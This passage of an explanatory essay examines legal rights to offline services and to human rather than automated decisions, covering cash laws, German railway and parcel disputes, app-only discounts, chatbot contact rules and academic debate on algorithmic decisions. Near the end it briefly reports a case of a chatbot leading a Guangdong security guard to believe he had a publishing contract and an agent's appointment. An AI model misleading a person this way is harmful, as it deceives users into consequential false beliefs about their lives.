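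Dao finds the same gap in EU law, which has softer language but no enforceable right. The difference lies in national and regional law, where Spain and Brussels protect offline access more strongly than Denmark does. The table applies each law to Ruth and Ines, assuming both need the kind of service that law covers.

| Law | Ruth, who can't use the app | Ines, who would rather not | If the authority refuses |
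|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein, constitution since 2014 | Counter or paper | Counter or paper | Administrative court, if individuals can enforce the clause |
| Schleswig-Holstein, planned from 2028 | Exemption, if she can prove she qualifies | Must use the account | Contest the refused exemption |
| Denmark, 2014 rules on digital post | Paper letters, if exempt | Must use the mailbox | Contest the refused exemption |
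| Belgium, equality rulings | Effective help, not necessarily paper | Nothing | Constitutional Court can annul the law |
| France, residence permits | Help, then an appointment if the website still fails | Must apply online | Administrative court |
| Brussels, ordinance of 2024 | Counter, phone and post, or an equivalent | The same | Court, citing the 2025 judgment |
| Spain, Law 39/2015 | Free choice of channel | The same | Administrative court |
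| Geneva and Neuchâtel | Probably an offline route | Probably the same | Cantonal courts, which must define "offline life" |
| Vietnam | Help from staff, but no right to it | Nothing | No specific remedy |

### Campaigns for a new right

On 23 May 2024, the 75th anniversary of the German constitution, Digitalcourage launched a petition for a right to a life without digital coercion. It wants all of Germany to have the protection that Schleswig-Holstein may be about to give up. EDRi quotes wording suggested by Heribert Prantl, a journalist and former judge, under which people's basic services "must not be made dependent on their use of digital services". This follows the choice model and would also apply to companies such as the railway and the parcel service, whose apps prompted the campaign.

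The petition had more than 30,000 signatures by November 2024 and 70,111 when Digitalcourage handed it to party groups in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 21 May 2026. A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of both federal chambers, and none is in sight, according to the submission to the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag that gave the 8% figure. The submission treats this as a reason to keep the state's own clause.

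A British petition, opened in May 2025, drew less support. It asked for a legal right to use certain services without a digital device, naming healthcare, education, banking, travel, culture and telephone communication. Like the German one, it sought this choice for everybody, "at any age". Parallel Parliament's *Provide a legal right to access certain services without a digital device* (2025) recorded 9,660 signatures shortly before the November deadline and projected a final total of 10,091. The government replies to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers a debate at 100,000. Under the Equality Act 2010, disabled people in the UK can already ask public bodies for reasonable adjustments, such as a paper form, but this doesn't cover Ruth, who isn't disabled.

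Belgium may be closest to a national right to an offline route. In April 2024 the law professor Elise Degrave called in the newspaper *Le Soir* for a constitutional right not to use the internet. The following month the outgoing parliament authorized the next one to amend Article 23 of the constitution, which covers social rights such as housing and healthcare, to add a right to a universal communication service. Lagasse and Van Drooghenbroeck think this could include a right not to use the internet. The next parliament isn't obliged to make the amendment, which needs two-thirds of the votes in both houses.

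Lagasse and Van Drooghenbroeck also doubt that a new clause would achieve much by itself. Belgians who struggle online already have a constitutional claim to support, and parliament would still have to write the laws that apply the clause to particular services. The main effect of a constitutional right would be to carry more weight against competing interests, such as a company's freedom to run its business as it likes. They want the right not to use the internet to come with help in using it, because they worry that a separate offline service could become permanent for people who would rather learn to use the main one.

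## Can private businesses insist on an app, a card or a chatbot?

Usually they can. The guarantees in Brussels, Spain and Schleswig-Holstein bind public authorities, whereas a private firm may normally decide whom it deals with and on what terms, which lawyers call freedom of contract. A café may refuse cash, and a shop may keep its best prices for people who install its app, as long as customers know the terms before they buy and no particular law forbids them. This principle rests on the assumption that customers who dislike the terms can go elsewhere. Most towns have another café, but Germany has hardly any long-distance railway besides Deutsche Bahn, and Ruth gains little by changing supermarkets if the next one has also moved its discounts into an app.

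Legislators and courts have limited this freedom one subject at a time, often while protecting something else, such as the currency or personal data. So Ruth and Ines have quite different rights at the till, the station and the bank.

### Cash at the till

In many countries, legal tender status means only that a creditor can't refuse banknotes for an existing debt, so it doesn't oblige a shop to accept them for a new purchase. A shop with a "cards only" sign has made card payment a condition of the sale, so a customer who insists on cash never owes it anything. In the United States, no federal law requires private businesses to take cash.

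The law in the euro area is less clear. In January 2021 the CJEU ruled on a dispute over paying the German broadcasting fee in cash. It held that legal tender status implies, in principle, a duty to accept banknotes, but that a state may limit this duty for reasons of public interest, such as the cost of collecting a fee from millions of households. The creditor was a public broadcaster, and the ruling doesn't settle how far a private business can refuse cash by putting up a sign.

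Norway has largely settled whether businesses can refuse cash. Since 1 October 2024, consumers have had the right to pay cash for purchases up to 20,000 kroner at staffed premises where a business takes payment. The rule exempts vending machines, unstaffed shops and places open only to a limited group, such as a staff canteen. The government wanted to help people who don't pay digitally and to keep a way of paying that works during a power cut or cyberattack.

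Massachusetts has required retailers to take cash since 1978. New Jersey, Rhode Island and Colorado have passed similar laws since 2019, as have cities including Philadelphia, San Francisco and New York. New York City lets a shop refuse cash if it has a machine that loads cash onto a prepaid card without a fee. This helps customers who have no bank account, but they still have to pay by card.

Retailers object that accepting cash means counting notes, keeping change, paying for secure transport and checking for forgeries, and that a full till attracts robbers. Consumer groups reply that card payments cost shops fees too. Denmark's payments act of 2018 requires most shops that take cards to take cash as well, but to reduce the risk of robbery it suspends this duty from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and from 8 p.m. in high-risk areas. The objection about cost remains, and it is most convincing from a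 small shop with few cash customers.

In June 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would write a duty to accept euro cash into EU law. In December 2025 national governments agreed on a strict version that would let shops and service providers in the euro area refuse cash only for online and other distance sales and at unstaffed points of sale. The European Parliament also has to agree, and the proposal is packaged with a more contested one on a digital euro. Until such a regulation applies, a café in Berlin can still accept only cards.

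Some countries have gone further and put cash in their constitutions. Slovakia did so in 2023 and Hungary in April 2025. In March 2026 Swiss voters rejected a popular initiative on cash but approved the government's counter-proposal, which requires the central bank to guarantee the supply of notes and coins. Swiss shops can still refuse cash. Hungary's constitution includes a right to pay with cash, which is closer to what Ruth would want.

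A right to pay with cash is of little use to people who can't get cash. Under a 2023 law, Britain's financial regulator requires large banks to maintain reasonable access to cash withdrawals and deposits, though shops can still refuse cash. In Germany, banks have closed branches and removed cash machines to cut costs, according to *Post- und Paketversorgung der Zukunft sichern* (2026) by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. The federation wants post offices to pay out cash.

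### How data protection law opened the ticket counter

Deutsche Bahn belongs to the German state but operates as a company, so constitutional promises about access to public offices don't cover its ticket counters. In autumn 2023 its machines stopped selling the cheapest long-distance fares, EDRi reports. Customers who went to a counter instead had to give an email address or a mobile number. Deutsche Bahn said it needed these details to tell passengers about delays. The data protection commissioner responsible for the company thought the data unnecessary and called the company's digital strategy "not very respectful".

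The vzbv sued, and in July 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt ruled against Deutsche Bahn. The GDPR requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, and the company couldn't show one. The GDPR does not, however, contain a right to buy a ticket offline.

Deutsche Bahn's most obvious ground for collecting the data was its contract with the passenger, since a company may use whatever data it needs to perform a contract. The court held that the contract was for transport, which the railway can provide without knowing a passenger's email address. Deutsche Bahn already sold standard fares without asking for contact details. Consent was not a valid ground either, because passengers who can't have the cheap ticket without handing over the data haven't freely consented. The law firm summary MTR Legal's *Higher Regional Court Rules Against Mandatory Provision of Email and Mobile Number*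 describes this as an unlawful tying of the ticket to the data, and adds that the court found no legitimate interest that would justify it. Deutsche Bahn must therefore sell its saver fares without collecting the data, as BigBrotherAwards' *Digitalzwang der Deutschen Bahn ausgebremst* (2025) reports.

Railway companies discussed the ruling at a meeting of their international legal association in January 2026. According to the association's own account (CIT, 2026), they thought the court had defined the contract too narrowly, because EU rules on passengers' rights also oblige railways to keep passengers informed. They also complained that the court had interfered with a company's freedom to offer some products only on certain conditions. The first objection has some weight, since most passengers would like a message when their train is cancelled. But Deutsche Bahn can message passengers who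 choose to give a phone number and announce delays at the station for everyone else.

The ruling helps Ines as much as Ruth. An equality claim would depend on whether Ines was able to use email, but under data protection law the railway has to justify needing her email address, so she doesn't have to explain herself. The data omnibus probably won't change this, because the Commission's new clause on contractual necessity covers automated decisions, not ticket sales.

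But the ruling protects only an offline route that already exists. It doesn't make Deutsche Bahn sell saver fares at its machines again or keep its counters open. If the company sold saver fares only online, it could argue that it needs an email address to deliver the ticket. Its discount card, the BahnCard, has been digital-only since mid-2024. After protests, Deutsche Bahn let customers who buy the card at a counter print out a substitute document, and told those who complained that this was temporary. The standard way to hold the card is the company's app, which contains trackers that users can't refuse because Deutsche Bahn classes them as necessary. Digitalcourage and its partners have sued over the trackers.

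### The parcel locker without a screen

DHL, the parcel arm of the former German post office, has a type of locker with no screen, card reader or internet connection. BigBrotherAwards explains that the customer's phone connects to the locker by Bluetooth and to DHL's data centre through the company's app, and that the locker doesn't open without that connection.

If a recipient is out when the courier calls, DHL may redirect the parcel to a locker, even if the recipient didn't choose one. DHL's *Now even more convenient* tells people in this position to download the app and take the code from their notification card to the locker. They can instead request a second delivery, but only within a limited time and through an option that EDRi describes as well hidden on DHL's website.

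Customers who want to receive parcels regularly at a locker have faced more steps. DHL Group (2025) lists registration on its website, an identity check and activation of a device in the app. In July 2025 the company announced a trial without registration, to win over customers who had found it too much trouble. The trial uses a pick-up code sent by email (BigBrotherAwards, *DHL testet Packstationen ohne Registrierung*, 2025). That would suit Ines, who has email and objects to the app, but not somebody who has neither email nor the app.

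The Frankfurt reasoning is harder to apply here. A train can run without the passenger's email address, but this locker can't open without a phone because DHL built it that way. A court would have to decide whether a company can make data necessary through its own choice of equipment. If so, companies could easily avoid the ruling by building equipment that needs the data.

Postal law offers a more direct remedy, because Deutsche Post has a legal duty to provide a basic service throughout Germany. The law lets recipients choose between delivery at the door, a suitable box at the door and a locker. After a failed delivery, the company must hold the parcel at the "nearest" collection point. But the act doesn't define "nearest" or mention smartphones, so a locker that Ruth can't open may qualify. The vzbv wants a legal standard based on actual travel time and a ban on requiring an app for basic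 postal services.

The law has recently moved in the other direction, and since 2025 automated stations have been able to count as post office branches. Deutsche Post must keep at least one branch in larger settlements, but the regulator can approve a machine instead after consulting the municipality. These machines sell stamps and handle parcels, and some customers will prefer them because they stay open after six. The vzbv objects that a damaged display can put the whole branch out of service.

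### Discounts that only the app gives

In May 2025 a German discount grocer advertised 15% off its entire range for customers who used its app. The vzbv sued under Germany's equal treatment act, arguing that the offer discriminated against older people, disabled people and children. It cited one survey in which 47% of people over 65 had no smartphone, and another in which 45% of people over 75 had none. These figures don't fit together well, since the share without a smartphone would be expected to be higher in the older group.

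In *Vorwurf der Diskriminierung bestimmter Verbrauchergruppen durch eine App-basierte Rabattgewährung*, its judgment of 18 March 2026, the appeal court OLG Bamberg dismissed the claim that the grocer's app-based discounts discriminated against certain groups of consumers. The judges held that the grocer offers the app to everyone aged 14 or over, and that phones are mass-market goods anyone may buy. They said the grocer isn't responsible when customers feel overwhelmed by an app and choose not to use it. If it were, they reasoned, the company might have to supply free phones with instructions. The court also found the claim about disability too vague, because phones can have voice control or a braille display.

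The judgment is weakest on indirect discrimination, which can result from treating everyone the same. If nearly half of over-65s have no smartphone, an app-only price affects them far more than it affects 30-year-olds, even if most older people could use the app. Their disadvantage might still be lawful. The grocer argued that German law allows businesses to grant special advantages where nobody has a strong interest in equal treatment, and a 15% discount is arguably such an advantage. Because the judges saw no different treatment, they didn't have to decide whether that exception applied or weigh the loss to older customers against the grocer's reasons.

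The grocer did treat children under 14 differently, but the court accepted its reason. The reason was that the app stores personal data and possibly shopping habits, and the law should protect children from this. Ines refuses the app for much the same reason, but she is 35 and the equal treatment act doesn't protect a preference for privacy.

The vzbv's similar case against Lidl also failed, according to Rundschau Online's *Gericht weist Klage gegen Lidl-App ab* (September 2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice will make the final ruling on how far a company may limit its discounts to digital channels. It has set a hearing on app-only discounts for 25 February 2027 (Schebitz, *Rabatte nur per App*, 2026).

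Opponents might also challenge the exchange of data for discounts. In a separate case, the vzbv argued that Lidl shouldn't call its app free when customers give their data in exchange. heise online's *Lidl Plus app* reports that the Stuttgart appeal court disagreed. The Frankfurt ruling looks more promising, since Deutsche Bahn also gave a lower price only to customers who handed over data. But a supermarket would answer that a loyalty scheme is a separate contract, which it can't run without knowing what members buy, an argument Deutsche Bahn couldn't make about a train journey.

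vzbv's *Supermarkt-Apps* (2026) found that only 18% of the consumers it surveyed try to read the apps' terms and privacy notices in full. It also found that some apps don't show the final price, which makes the discount hard to judge. The supermarkets have a cheap way out of the dispute, because a paper coupon or a plastic card at the till would give Ruth the discount without a phone. Ines would accept the coupon, and would probably refuse a card that recorded her purchases.

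### Getting past the chatbot

EU law gives buyers of financial services a limited right to talk to a person. Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, covers financial contracts made at a distance, such as online or by phone. If a firm explains its product through online tools, such as a chatbot or a robo-adviser, the customer can request and obtain human intervention before signing, and afterwards only in justified cases. Where another EU law has its own rules on explaining a particular product, those rules apply instead.

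Human intervention means less here than in Article 22 of the GDPR, because the employee only has to explain the contract and needn't have any power over whether the customer gets it. As under Article 22, the intervention can take place in a chat window, so Ruth gets no offline route.

Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, covers suppliers of basic services, including energy, water, transport, post, telecoms and banking, as well as large companies in other sectors. These companies may not rely solely on automated systems, and a customer who phones can ask for a person. They must answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average and resolve most complaints within 15 working days. The law took effect in late December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt, so customers should be able to hold them to it from the end of this month.

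Without the answering deadline, a company could satisfy the right to speak to a person by keeping callers in a queue for an hour. Companies can still disappoint customers with an agent who answers at once but isn't allowed to do anything, and this is harder for a regulator to measure than waiting time.

German postal law obliges companies to run a transparent complaints procedure but sets no deadlines. The vzbv wants the regulator to require an acknowledgement within 24 hours and a proper answer within five working days. It does not oppose chatbots, which suit simple questions and work outside office hours. Consumer centres recorded more than 4,600 complaints about postal services in 2025, of which 9% were about customer support and 28% about deliveries or services that were never provided. People who complain to a consumer centre are not a representative sample, but the figures suggest that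 non-delivery was a bigger problem for them than customer support.

The United States has no comparable federal right. In August 2024 the Biden administration announced plans for a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but left office without issuing one. A Senate bill of July 2025, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to tell callers at the start when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to an agent in the United States on request. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors were mainly concerned about American jobs, but it would also help callers who want to speak to a person.

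Some states require only disclosure. Maine, for instance, passed a law in 2025 that requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot they might reasonably mistake for a human, but does not require businesses to offer a human instead.

### A digital identity that people may decline

The EU's clearest protection for people who refuse a technology concerns identity documents. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app where people can keep official proof of identity and documents such as a driving licence, and show them online or in person.

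Article 5a of the regulation makes the wallet voluntary. People who don't use one must not face restrictions or disadvantages in access to public and private services or to work, and they must still be able to identify themselves by other existing means. This goes further than the Frankfurt ruling because it applies to private firms in general and expressly forbids worse terms for those who refuse. A bank would struggle to defend charging €5 more to open an account with a passport than with the wallet.

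From late 2027, banks and companies in several other sectors, including energy, transport and telecoms, will have to accept the wallet when a customer chooses to use it, if the law or a contract requires them to identify customers securely online. The smallest firms are exempt. A bank that has to accept the wallet can also be forbidden to require it.

The rule protects people only from having to use the wallet. The "other existing means" may also be digital, so the rule would let a bank ask Ruth to log in with its own app instead. Banking law determines whether the bank may do that.

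Banks have a better security argument for requiring an app than most businesses do. EU payment rules require them to check most online payments in two independent ways, and a code generated in an app is harder to steal than one sent by text message. But a small card reader that produces codes is also secure and works without a smartphone. The Commission's 2023 proposal for a new payment services regulation would forbid banks from making these checks depend on having a smartphone. Negotiators for governments and Parliament reached a provisional deal on the regulation in November 2025. Under the proposed rule, Ruth would still need some device to bank online, but her bank could not insist on a smartphone.

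### Which services justify a stricter rule

Digitalcourage (2026), which campaigns against digital coercion, uses the term whenever a provider offers no analogue or privacy-friendly alternative although one would be feasible and sensible. This includes services that require an account with personal details or consent to cookies. If the law required every business to offer such an alternative, the rule would affect a large share of online shops, and courts would have to decide case by case what is sensible.

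The case for requiring businesses to offer an offline alternative is stronger if people can't reasonably do without the service and can't easily find another provider. Post, public transport, energy, water, a basic bank account and a telephone connection meet both conditions in most places. Private companies in several of these sectors already accept duties that cafés don't have, so this requirement would add to existing obligations. In telecoms, for example, *The European Electronic Communications Code* (Łazarska and Rogalski, 2026) points out that the EU regulates networks and communication services rather than leaving them purely to the market. The requirement would also have public support in transport, where EDRi cites a survey for the vzbv in which 96% agreed that people without internet access or a smartphone must still be able to use every service.

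Food and medicine shops need a narrower rule. Customers can usually choose between several, but they can't postpone the purchase, and a card system can fail in every shop at once. This justifies requiring staffed shops to take cash, as Norway does, but not requiring them to offer every discount on paper, unless app prices become the normal prices and everyone else pays a surcharge. The vzbv thinks this is already happening, because cheaper food increasingly requires an app and printed leaflets are disappearing. Regulators could check this by comparing the price of the same basket with and without the app.

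## Why would anyone be entitled to a human decision?

Legislators have restricted automated decisions more often than they have explained why people need human ones. Of the 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone. But the legal scholar Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found little evidence of which concerns led the EU to adopt its rule on automated decisions in 1995.

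Shany (2023) observes that people who have won recognition for new human rights have relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to a human decision already has some political support, so the moral claims need the closest examination. These claims concern only who decides, not whether people can apply offline.

### Dignity and the rubber stamp

Anyone with power over a person should treat her as somebody with a point of view, not merely as an object to sort. Software can't do this, because it has no idea that anybody is there. If both claims are true, a human has to decide. The first claim goes back to Kant, who held that we must never use people merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a similar idea in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the state shoot down hijacked planes in certain circumstances.

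But officials can treat people as objects too. A housing officer with forty people waiting might glance at Ruth's file, ask why she doesn't work more and turn her down where the queue can hear. Huq thinks software may humiliate people less than a hurried official does, because claimants don't have to reveal their troubles to a powerful stranger who may dislike them.

An official who only signs what the software has written hardly treats Ruth as a person either. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to have software draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A referee would sign the draft, or revise it if he disagreed. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. In five minutes a referee can catch an obvious mistake, but he has little time to consider what the claimant said at the hearing.

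Officials don't always follow the software. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well, and chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of getting in. These officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university set no cut-off score. A referee who starts from a finished ruling will probably find that ruling harder to ignore.

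Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that careless officials don't justify using software instead. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that machines should take over because humans decide badly. They think it overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that everybody should have a human decision, because people differ in what they find humiliating. Ruth may want to explain her hours to somebody, while a neighbour who has just lost his job may be relieved that nobody at the agency will know.

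### The person the rule doesn't fit

Software that learns from past cases relies on patterns, and every pattern has exceptions. Suppose Ruth's agency finds that claims sent late on a Sunday from a borrowed phone often contain mistakes, so its software scores such claims as more likely to be wrong. Ruth's claim fits the pattern but is correct. She shouldn't lose the benefit because of other people's mistakes. Only someone who looks at her particular case can see that she is an exception, so a person should decide it.

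Reuben Binns, who studies how law and computing interact, has defended a version of this argument. In his view, individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, which requires human judgement to the extent that it can be achieved. He accepts that individual justice can conflict with other kinds of fairness, such as treating similar cases consistently.

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) shift the burden to the organisation, arguing that it should not presume a rule fits a person, even if the rule is highly accurate. It should apply the rule only after taking due care, in proportion to the possible harm, to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception. Whether it has taken enough care depends on how far the rule accounts for the individual, how uncertain the result is and how much harm a mistake would do. An organisation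 could meet this standard without having a human decide every case, for instance by sending only disputed claims to a caseworker, as Kela does.

Huq objects that people generalise as well. Governments rely on statistics about whole populations when they require seat belts or vaccinations, and a program can take in facts about an individual if its designers design it to. He does see a problem when the state uses statistics to blame someone for a past act.

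If a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time, its owner may believe that it is blue at noon without looking. He would probably be right, but he would believe the same if it were green. A friend who looked at the screen would notice the difference. Punishment based on statistical evidence like the owner's doesn't deter anyone, because people gain nothing by behaving well if the state judges them by how others behave.

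Huq doesn't think this justifies a general right, because most government software makes predictions and because deterrence is the state's concern, not the individual's. But Ruth's agency scores claims for likely fraud or error, so the score is partly a judgement about whether she told the truth. Ruth has an interest in not being falsely accused, whatever the effect on deterrence.

### Somebody to answer for it

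People who exercise power over others should give reasons, take responsibility and relent when a rule produces a cruel result. On this argument, software can't do any of these things, so a human must make the decision.

The claim about reasons is weaker than it was when Huq wrote in 2020, because a system like Nevada's can take in what a claimant said and produce a written analysis. The analysis might not describe how the software reached its result, but officials also sometimes come up with their reasons after deciding.

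Huq adds that the state often gives no reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, declines to hear appeals and doesn't explain why. The people who design a decision system do have reasons, which they settle in advance when they choose its data and aim, and officials can't easily change those reasons later to suit a particular case. Mercy can't be the basis of a right because nobody is entitled to it.

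These points are stronger for decisions in general than for Ruth's. The designers' reasons explain why the agency uses the system, but not why it should refuse a woman whose hours fell in March, because the designers knew nothing about her. Nobody has a right to mercy, but lawmakers often write something like it into the rules, for example by letting an agency waive a debt in cases of exceptional hardship. A claimant is then entitled to have the agency properly consider whether to use that power.

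Huq's own distinction between rules and standards helps show when a human decision matters. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, and a driver who did 70 gains little from explaining herself. A duty to drive reasonably is a standard, which leaves room for facts that nobody listed beforehand. An official can add little when the question is whether a bank statement is missing, but much more when it is whether someone faces hardship. Huq replies that repeated use tends to turn a standard into a set of smaller rules. That is probably true of common cases, but lawmakers include hardship clauses for the uncommon ones.

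Responsibility doesn't require a human decision in every case. The head of an agency can answer for a program she approved and can switch off, just as she answers for letters she has never read.

### The chance to argue back

Ruth knows her new hours and the agency doesn't. The person affected by a decision often has facts that the decision-maker lacks, so fairness requires that she can challenge the result. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, make this case for the United States, where recent proposals had focused on regulating AI systems as a whole. They want to add an individual right to contest decisions, modeled on due process, the constitutional principle that the state must follow fair procedures before it deprives someone of liberty or property.

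Kaminski and Urban sort systems for contesting decisions along two scales, one from precise rules to loose standards and the other from mainly a procedure to a procedure plus a substantive right. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a refused customer a procedure but doesn't specify when she should win.

A right to contest a decision is also different from a right to a human reviewer, since in Brazil software may carry out the review. Ruth first needs to see the data. The refusal letter gave a mismatch between her income and the agency's records as the reason, but she couldn't tell that the records were out of date without seeing them. Stewart (2026) calls this problem explanation without evidence in *Beyond Explanation*.

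Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those with a result, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Stewart warns that selection probably explains much of the gap, since stronger cases may be more likely to reach the stage where evidence comes out. Even with full access to the evidence, challengers lost all six cases against online platforms, because American law shields platforms from liability.

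Stewart proposes letting people rerun a decision with different facts before they go to court, without showing them how the model works. Ruth could replace the old payroll figure with the current one, see whether the refusal became an award, and send the result to the agency.

Huq's objection to appeals starts from a case that the data scientist Cathy O'Neil reported. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into it and found the mistake. Huq finds the case troubling but warns against building a system around it. People with bad claims will appeal too, he argues, and reviewers will believe some of them. Each undeserved award may leave less for somebody in need. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the claim, and appeals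 take staff time away from fixing the software.

He considers a narrower version in which only people who just missed the cut-off can appeal, but he has doubts about that too. It would work badly for Ruth, since a wrong payroll figure could put her far past the cut-off.

The worry about dishonest appeals is less serious when documents can settle the matter. An officer can check Ruth's payslips by phoning the school kitchen, and a claimant who invented her hours would have trouble hiding it. Appeals can also help the agency fix the software. If fifty tenants in a month show that the payroll records are out of date, the agency learns of a fault it might have missed by testing the program on those same records. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help diagnose such faults, though he prefers audits.

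### Huq's alternative

These objections belong to a longer argument, which Huq limits to decisions by the state:

1. People already shape every machine decision when they choose its data and its goal. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person steps in after the software has classified somebody.
2. That person should improve the results. American law promises a procedure with an acceptable rate of error, not a correct answer every time, and Huq thinks that human review generally adds errors.
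3. Dignity, reasons and individual attention don't require a human, because officials often fail to provide them and well-designed software sometimes can.
4. Software may strengthen organisations that are already powerful, but scattered individuals who each ask for a human won't change that. Breaking up the power itself would do more.
5. The limits on software should therefore come from what it can't do. The state shouldn't use it where there is too little data, where there is nothing sound to predict, or where the decision involves a moral judgement.

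Huq would consider giving people "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" wherever software is suitable. He means a decision by a system that doesn't rely on flawed data, meets normal industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. He calls the proposal tentative and leaves much of the detail for later work.

Whether human review adds errors is an empirical question, and a right to it would be hard to defend if it made most people's results worse. But even a well-calibrated system makes mistakes. If Ruth's agency wrongly refused 1% of 200,000 claimants, 2,000 people would lose their benefit, and the system might still meet Huq's standard. Huq compares this to criminal trials, where society tolerates some wrongful convictions. But convicted people can appeal, and a court would not dismiss a prisoner's new evidence because the overall error rate was acceptable.

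Ruth would also find it hard to enforce a right to good calibration, because she sees only her own result. She would depend on audits, and New York's hiring law is a discouraging precedent because few of the employers that investigators checked had published any.

Other scholars have reacted to Huq in different ways. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese agrees with him and expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions where these are better. Ruth might one day ask for the software to decide instead of an officer. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right has failed, whether its purpose is accuracy or dignity, but argues that people should therefore have more influence. He would involve humans "before, after, and above the loop". For example, an agency could let claimants'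 groups comment before it adopts a system, hear complaints afterwards and give somebody the power to withdraw the system.

### Uses that are wrong whoever signs

Some critics think the choice between human and software misses the main problem. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object to systems that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. These systems usually predict a stand-in for what matters, such as arrests instead of crimes. People's futures are also hard to predict, and even a correct prediction may not show what to do. Wang and colleagues examined eight such systems, found that their criticisms applied to all of them, and concluded that redesign wouldn't easily fix the problems.

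The admissions experiment gives some support to the worry about arbitrary predictions. Although the two models were about equally accurate overall, they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. An applicant's score therefore depended a good deal on which model the university used.

If a prediction is unsound, Ruth gains little from having an officer sign it. An opt-out would free her from the score, but the agency would keep scoring everyone who didn't know they could opt out.

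Abandoning software can make things worse. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a program that found defective water pipes. Huq notes that people choosing where to dig then found far fewer. But Flint's program made predictions about pipes, whereas Wang and colleagues are concerned with predictions about people. An agency that stopped predicting what claimants will do wouldn't have to rely on officials' hunches, since it could apply fixed rules to established facts, as Kela does. Huq is also closer to Wang and colleagues than the title of his article suggests, because he wouldn't let software evaluate employees if nobody can define a sound measure of their performance.

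Another weakness of an opt-out is that people can use it only if they recognise that somebody is making a decision about them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) looks beyond automated refusals to how AI affects life-changing choices such as a career. It describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems and came to believe, from a chatbot's messages, that he had a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and an appointment with an agent, but nobody came. Ji argues that in less extreme cases people seem to choose freely although a system has already shaped which futures look realistic to them, and that those with few other advisers and little room for mistakes suffer most.

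Something similar could happen on a small scale if Ruth's app suggested benefits and left out one she could have had. She would have no refusal to contest and no reason to look for an opt-out. Ji recommends recording the assumptions behind such advice and giving people a second chance when it turns out badly.

### Opt-out, review or ban

Dignity is the best argument for an advance opt-out. Only Ruth knows whether she would feel worse being judged by an officer or by a program, and a review five weeks later comes too late to spare her the experience. But the opt-out is worth having only if it gets her someone with time to listen, rather than the five-minute referee.

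The arguments from exceptions and from contestation support human review, but neither gives Ruth a reason to refuse software that might have accepted her within seconds, since she needs a person only once something has gone wrong. Even then, if the mistake is purely factual, rerunning the software with corrected data may be enough. People often don't know that they are exceptions, so Cen and Raghavan's argument also supports requiring the agency to send doubtful cases to staff before it rejects anyone.

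Accountability is mostly a reason to impose duties on the organisation, such as naming a person who can change both the result and the system. But where the law calls for moral judgement or mercy, it is also a reason to ban full automation, as Finland does for discretionary benefits. An opt-out would be too weak, because claimants who didn't know to ask for a person would never get the judgement they are legally entitled to.

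The argument against predicting what people will do supports the widest ban, which would apply even when an official signs the decision. Such a ban would also take away software that some people are happy with, so it matters a lot who bears the burden of proof. Huq asks critics to show that a human would do better, while Wang and colleagues would require developers to show that their system does no harm before anyone uses it.

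## Are human decisions any better than automated ones?

Human decisions are often worse. Since the 1950s, researchers have compared people with formulas and software that predict the same thing from the same information, and people have seldom done better. But people have an advantage when they have relevant information that the software lacks, such as Ruth's new hours at the school kitchen. An opt-out would let a person decide her case instead, so its value depends on whether that person would learn relevant facts about her that the software didn't have.

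### Seventy years of comparisons

*Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with a simple formula in making predictions, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. They did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview, so Ruth might not get a better decision by meeting an officer.

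Meehl also described when to ignore a formula. If it gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Tuesday, somebody who hears that he has just broken his leg should predict that he won't go. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often, and they can lose more accuracy by overriding the formula on weak grounds than they gain from the real exceptions.

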